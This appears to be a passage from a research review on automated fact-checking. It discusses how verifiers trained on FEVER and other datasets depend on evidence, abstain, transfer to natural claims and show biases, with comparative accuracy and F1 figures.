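Large models can still learn to ignore evidence when trained on FEVER. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER claims with their evidence, its accuracy rose from 83 to 96 percent. After four rounds of deletions had removed the cited evidence, the fine-tuned model kept 89 percent of that accuracy and was still right about 86 percent of the time. Before fine-tuning, it had kept only 32 percent of its accuracy. A claim-only RoBERTa had scored 79 percent on FEVER's supported and refuted claims, so stock phrases could account for much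 of the remaining accuracy, and memory for the rest.

This outcome was likely because Deng and colleagues had left FEVER's NEI claims out of the training data, so the model had no examples of abstaining to learn from. They then added a copy of each training example with the evidence removed and NEI as the right answer. The retrained model was almost as accurate on FEVER (95.7 percent) and kept only 1 percent of its accuracy after a single deletion. It kept 4 to 8 percent on SciFact, Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID, none of which it had trained on. Artificial claims can therefore teach a large model to depend on evidence, including on other datasets. On Climate-FEVER, however, the model was 75 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. All the test claims there are either supported or refuted, so every NEI answer counts as an error, which puts a model that has learned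 to abstain at a disadvantage.

Training on natural claims can still go wrong in the way Hansen and colleagues found with BERT. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal representations of AVeriTeC claims. Its macro-F1 fell from 62.6 with the claim alone to 60.7 with evidence from before the claim, although the same evidence had helped when Qwen3 was prompted instead. The classifier received a heavily compressed version of the representations, which may have lost some of the evidence.

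Verifiers trained on artificial claims still transfer unevenly to natural ones. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* trained a detector on Llama's internal representations of model-written claims. Its ROC-AUC was 89 on new claims of the same kind and 99 on the template claims about cities, but only 67 on the natural claims in AVeriTeC and 57 on those in X-Fact.

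How researchers build a test can still reveal its answers, even to newer models. *SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on paired scientific claims, using models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The best combination of models scored 73.0 on the contest's measure for pairs. Adding a "pair prior", apparently a rule based on how the organisers paired the claims, raised the score to 93.5. Someone checking a single rumour could not use such a rule.

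However, training on FEVER is no longer clearly the best way to prepare a verifier for natural claims. Strong and colleagues compared QA-NatVer, trained on 64 FEVER claims, with Llama 3 8B, which they only prompted for a verdict.

| Test set | Kind of claim | QA-NatVer, trained on FEVER (macro-F1) | Llama 3 8B, prompted (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | Natural | 44.7 | 51.3 |
| SciFact | Partly natural | 52.0 | 52.8 |
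| PubHealth | Natural | 61.8 | 78.2 |
| HoVer | Artificial | 62.4 | 55.3 |
| DanFEVER (Danish) | Artificial | 63.6 | 52.8 |

Training on FEVER helped on the two datasets that resemble it, while prompting did better on the others. The systems also use different language models, so training isn't the only difference between them. Strong and colleagues warn that Llama 3 may have trained on some of the test data. Prompting a small model wasn't a great advance, either. RoBERTa-large has less than a twentieth of Llama's parameters, but after training on FEVER it had come within three points of Llama's score on Climate-FEVER and beaten it on SciFact, though with a somewhat different selection of evidence.

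Verifiers trained on FEVER often failed on natural claims by answering NEI. Prompted models seem more inclined to answer "false", as Qwen3 did when names were missing. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to rate how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. At the paper's cut-off, the model caught 92 percent of the false and mostly false claims but recognised only 52 percent of the true and mostly true ones. Its overall accuracy was about 89 percent, lower than the 91 percent it would have reached by always answering "false". This tendency is hard to see in collections of fact-checks because they contain so few true claims, but a verifier with it would wrongly flag many ordinary posts.
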